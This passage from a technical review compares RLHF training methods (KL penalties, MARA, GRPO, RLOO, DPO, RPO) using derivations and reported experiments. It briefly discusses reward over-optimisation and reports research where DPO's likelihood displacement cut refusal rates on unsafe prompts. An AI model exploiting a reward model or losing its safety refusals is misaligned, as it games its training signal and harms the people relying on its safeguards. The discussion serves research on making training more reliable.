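Another option is to change the direction of the KL penalty. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and whose scores differ by 0.1 points, a forward KL penalty with β = 0.02 leaves the lower-scored answer a probability of 9%, compared with 0.7% under reverse KL. With β = 0.001, forward KL leaves it only 0.5%. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that either penalty can have a narrow optimum, although the forward one narrows much more slowly as β falls. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026), which uses checkable rewards, argues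 that choosing the right divergence is a powerful way to keep reasoning models diverse. *SAGE* instead keeps the usual penalty and adjusts the reference model to give more weight to neglected approaches at points where several seem plausible.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer $z$ in the batch that is most probable under the reference model. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

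$$\bar r(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad y_z = z$$

The extra term exactly offsets the reference model's bias toward some answers, so the optimal policy gives all good answers the same probability. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned in many runs to produce both almost equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests with a learned reward, and scored the results with a second reward model:

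| Method | Second reward model's score | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, another method without a critic | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest scores and the most distinct answers, but its embedding distance was below the original model's and no better than GRPO's. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version can't be distinguished from the original model on that measure.

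MARA also risks reward over-optimisation when used with preference rewards. Adding the new reward to the usual KL penalty cancels π_ref for every answer above the threshold and leaves only an entropy bonus. The policy then has no incentive to stay near the reference model among the highest-scoring answers, where over-optimisation occurs. It was not apparent in this experiment, since the second reward model's scores rose, but a longer run would need the same independent checks as any run with a weak penalty.

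Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often the outcome appears in a group of samples, which makes its final probability proportional to its reward. With Gemma-3 4B, they tested this on three puzzles that have many valid solutions. The share of solutions found rose from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%, compared with ordinary GRPO. These are large gains, but the method is hard to apply to RLHF, for three reasons:

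- Sinha and colleagues state that it doesn't directly apply to PPO with a learned critic.
- Long answers are almost never identical, so each appears once in its group. Every reward is then divided by the same number, which has no effect once GRPO has rescaled the advantages. A program would first have to group answers by meaning.
- Preference rewards have no natural zero. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to probabilities of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but adding 10 to each, which changes nothing about people's preferences, leads to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36.

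Both groups also tested their methods on molecule design, but the results don't show which method is better. On one task with the same score threshold, the shared baseline found 5,433 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments and 1 in Sinha and colleagues', so the set-ups must have differed greatly.

For SFT, Karouzos and colleagues recommend using example answers from several models instead of one or two. Their comparison of Think and Instruct fits this recommendation, but they did not test it by changing only the data. Turning off Think's written reasoning at inference lowered accuracy by up to 32% without making the answers more varied.

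Dierking and colleagues propose a remedy that uses PPO-style updates. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear in answers to a contested question, and training maximises the usual penalised reward while keeping the answers close to those proportions. In theory, this changes only the balance between perspectives and leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged within each one. In their experiments, it raised the reward on one value dimension while moving the balance of views on another closer to the target. A language model has to classify each answer by perspective, and the method protects only the perspectives the developer lists.

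## Whether another training method avoids the conflict

If PPO caused the conflict between reward and likelihood, a different training method would remove it. Each of the main alternatives leaves out some part of PPO:

| Method | What it leaves out | What it uses | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) | Critic | Fresh answers with scores | The KL-penalised optimum, as in PPO |
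| GRPO | Critic | Fresh answers, with scores rescaled for each prompt | Similar, but with a different effective β for each prompt |
| Reward-weighted SFT | Critic, sampling during training | Fixed answers with scores | The KL-penalised optimum |
| Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | Critic, reward model, sampling during training | Fixed comparisons | The KL-penalised optimum, if the comparisons cover enough answers |
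| Best-of-$n$ | All weight updates | $n$ answers to each request, with scores | A different distribution, with no trained policy |

### Removing the critic

REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method with a baseline. RLOO generates several answers to each prompt and sets the baseline for each answer to the average score of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last one is 2 and its advantage is 4. The advantages of the first three are −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Lambert explains that leaving out an answer's own score keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

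With the KL penalty in the reward, RLOO maximizes the same objective as PPO, so it has the same optimum, with the same drop in likelihood. It avoids the memory use and errors of a critic, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the four advantages become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. This changes the optimum. For GRPO without clipping and with many answers per prompt, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that each round of training leads to the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the *standardised* reward divided by β. In the three-response example at β = 1, repeating this calculation converges to probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45 for A, B and C, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for PPO. The log-likelihood of the SFT answers falls by 0.48 nats instead of 0.27.

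Standardising matters most when the answers to a prompt are almost equally good. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, their standardised scores are +1 and −1 whether people prefer one slightly or strongly. GRPO can therefore narrow the policy on questions where people hardly care which answer they get.

### Reaching the same optimum without reinforcement learning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, replace reinforcement learning with weighted likelihood training. They sample answers from the reference model and maximise

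$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

This minimises the forward KL divergence from the KL-penalised optimum to the policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, the weights are 0.46 for A, 1.26 for B and 3.43 for C. Multiplying them by the SFT frequencies gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which is exactly PPO's optimum. A method with no policy gradient, clipping or critic loses the same 0.27 nats of likelihood, so PPO can't be the cause of this part of the conflict.

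The method has practical limits. $Z$ is an average over all possible answers, but Du and colleagues approximate it with answers to other prompts in the same batch, most of which would be very improbable replies to the given prompt. A fixed set of answers may also contain none of the rare, excellent ones that a small β favours. Du and colleagues report that, in their own tests, the method gave better results than DPO and trained more than five times as fast as GRPO.

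Best-of-$n$ sampling, like filtering the SFT model's samples, causes no interference, but it still moves probability between answers. Choosing the best of four samples in the three-response example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The SFT answers lose 0.63 nats of log-likelihood under this distribution, compared with 0.43 under the KL-penalised optimum with the same mean reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling also requires generating $n$ answers for every request.

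### When DPO and PPO share an optimum

DPO starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

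$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as supervised classification, since training needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs.

DPO and PPO reach the same optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons link all the answers the reference model can give, the networks are flexible enough, and both methods train to convergence. In the three-response example, enough comparisons of A with B and B with C would lead DPO to give A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 at β = 1.

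If no comparison includes C, DPO's loss determines only the odds between A and B. Probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for A, B and C then have the same loss as 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. PPO has a related problem, because its reward model was trained on the same comparisons and has no data on C either. But when the policy starts to produce C, PPO's samples include it, and the KL penalty applies to them.

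*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In the paper's counterexample, the reference model gives one answer zero probability, but DPO can give it a probability of 0.9. A softmax gives every answer a positive probability, and under that condition any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the KL-penalised optimum for some reward that fits the comparisons equally well. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DPO is worse for real language models.

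Their small simulation is more relevant. It used eight prompts and eight possible responses, and compared only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated such responses, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

Suppose the SFT model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.3. DPO could move them to 0.6 and 0.06, or to 0.1 and 0.01. The odds are 10 to 1 in both cases, so the loss is identical. But in the second case, the preferred answer has lost three quarters of its probability, and the total probability of all answers other than these two has grown from 0.3 to 0.89.

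*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. This can be harmless. In the three-response example, people prefer B to A, but B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.05 at the β = 0.25 optimum because C is better still. Displacement is harmful when the probability goes to worse answers.

With a separate logit for each answer, a small DPO step on a single comparison always raises the preferred answer's probability. Shared weights can reverse this. Suppose training can move the model only along one direction, on which "Never" sits at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. Preferring "No" to "Never" means moving in the positive direction, which favours "Yes" most of all:

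| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.80 | −1 | 0.43 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.15 | −2 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.05 | +2 | 0.54 |

The DPO loss has fallen because the odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from about 5 to 1 to more than 14 to 1. However, the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because most of the gain went to variants such as "yes".

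The same effect weakened safety training, even when the compared answers came from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to lower the likelihood of one refusal relative to the other. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

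Razin and colleagues score each pair of answers to find the pairs that cause displacement. They add up the network's internal vectors over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared magnitude of the preferred answer's sum. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement, while similarity in wording did not predict it. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for answer length, prevented the fall in refusals.

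Displacement also occurs on held-out test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers. PPO has some protection because answers that gain probability appear in later batches and are scored. If "Yes" scored badly, the next updates would lower its probability. DPO never samples "Yes", so nothing in its loss corrects the shift.

### Why an SFT loss helps

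Adding the negative log probability of the preferred answer to the DPO loss breaks the tie in the two-number example. This extra loss is 0.51 when the preferred answer's probability is 0.6 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the same term from caution about the reward. Many reward functions fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, so they look for the policy that does best under an unfavourable one. An imaginary adversary chooses a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy as small an advantage as possible over a baseline answer $y_b$, such as the preferred answer in the data. Under suitable conditions, the order of the two choices can be swapped, so that the policy responds optimally to each reward. Its penalised advantage over the baseline is then

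$$\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y_b) = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}$$

The reference model is fixed, so minimising this quantity means maximising the log probability of $y_b$, which is what SFT does. The full method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), minimises $L_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, where η sets the adversary's strength. For a single comparison, adding the SFT term changes the direction of DPO's gradient, whereas changing β only rescales it.

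Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between RPO's policy and any policy the data covers well shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. When $R$ is 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak for datasets of ordinary size.

In experiments, the preferred answers kept a notably higher log probability under RPO than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for a Mistral model and 54% for a Gemma model. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is clearly different from 50%. RPO also scored higher than DPO on two chat benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, the scores out of 10 were 7.38 to 7.28 for the Mistral model and 7.92 to 7.69 for the Gemma model.

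The SFT term is not always the best remedy. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiments, it stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering the data raised the rate more. The SFT term also raises the probability of every preferred answer, even a mediocre one. In the three-response example, if the data compared B with A, the term would raise the probability of B even though C scores higher.

### Comparisons between the methods

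In the best-known comparison of PPO with DPO, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with each method on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, then had GPT-4 compare the answers. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead was smaller, 36% to 28%, against *iterative DPO*, which repeatedly samples new answers and labels them with a reward model. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to explain part of PPO's advantage.

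On safety data, DPO's results depended heavily on the starting model and the comparisons:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers from the same dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs where both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
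| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

PPO was the only method that was both very safe and fairly helpful. However, the final benchmark table used the DPO version that scored −2.86 for helpfulness, not the one that scored 2.46.

The largest differences were in programming, where tests checked the code. The table gives the share of problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. APPS allowed five attempts per problem, and CodeContests allowed ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples.

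| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO needed careful tuning to achieve this. With a batch size of 64 and no normalisation of advantages, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half of SFT's score. Normalising advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3% and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT. These 2024 experiments are better evidence about how well each method can learn a task than about the conflict, because they didn't measure likelihood on pretraining text or the loss of unrelated abilities.

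A newer test measured drift. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness prompts, with three random seeds per method. They compared existing methods with their own, Rejection-Gated Policy Optimization (RGPO):

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
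| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| DPO | Not reported | 0.079 ± 0.020 |
| RGPO | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

GRPO drifted 1.8 times as far as PPO, but removing the critic may not be the reason. PPO had a penalty for leaving the reference model and GRPO had none, although *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that GRPO can include one. A fair test would give both the same penalty or compare them at equal reward. DPO's low divergence is also hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues did not score its answers with the same reward model, though they could have. DPO may have drifted less because it learned less. The differences in reward are within the variation between seeds.

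Some effects persist when the algorithm changes. In small experiments, *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) compared preference training before and after distilling a model into a smaller one. Training before distillation, with a reference model that covered more of the desired answers, gave higher rewards under PPO, GRPO and DPO.

The alignment tax also appears without PPO, as Kim and colleagues found with DPO and Lin and colleagues with rejection sampling.

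### Who still uses PPO

PPO became the standard for RLHF largely because of OpenAI. InstructGPT's developers described their PPO training in detail, and Lambert writes that ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO. OpenAI also reported using PPO for GPT-4, and the 2023 Qwen report describes a PPO stage. In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, but noted that DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks.

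Public accounts of training from 2025 vary in detail. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning, while OpenAI didn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm in its account of the GPT-4o update. A company's use of PPO in 2023 is weak evidence about its current models, and these cases are too few to show how common PPO is for preference training in 2026.

Lambert writes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved from preference rewards to checkable ones, and that many teams that adapted RLHF code for reasoning have turned the penalty off. A team that reuses such code for preference training should first check whether the penalty is on.
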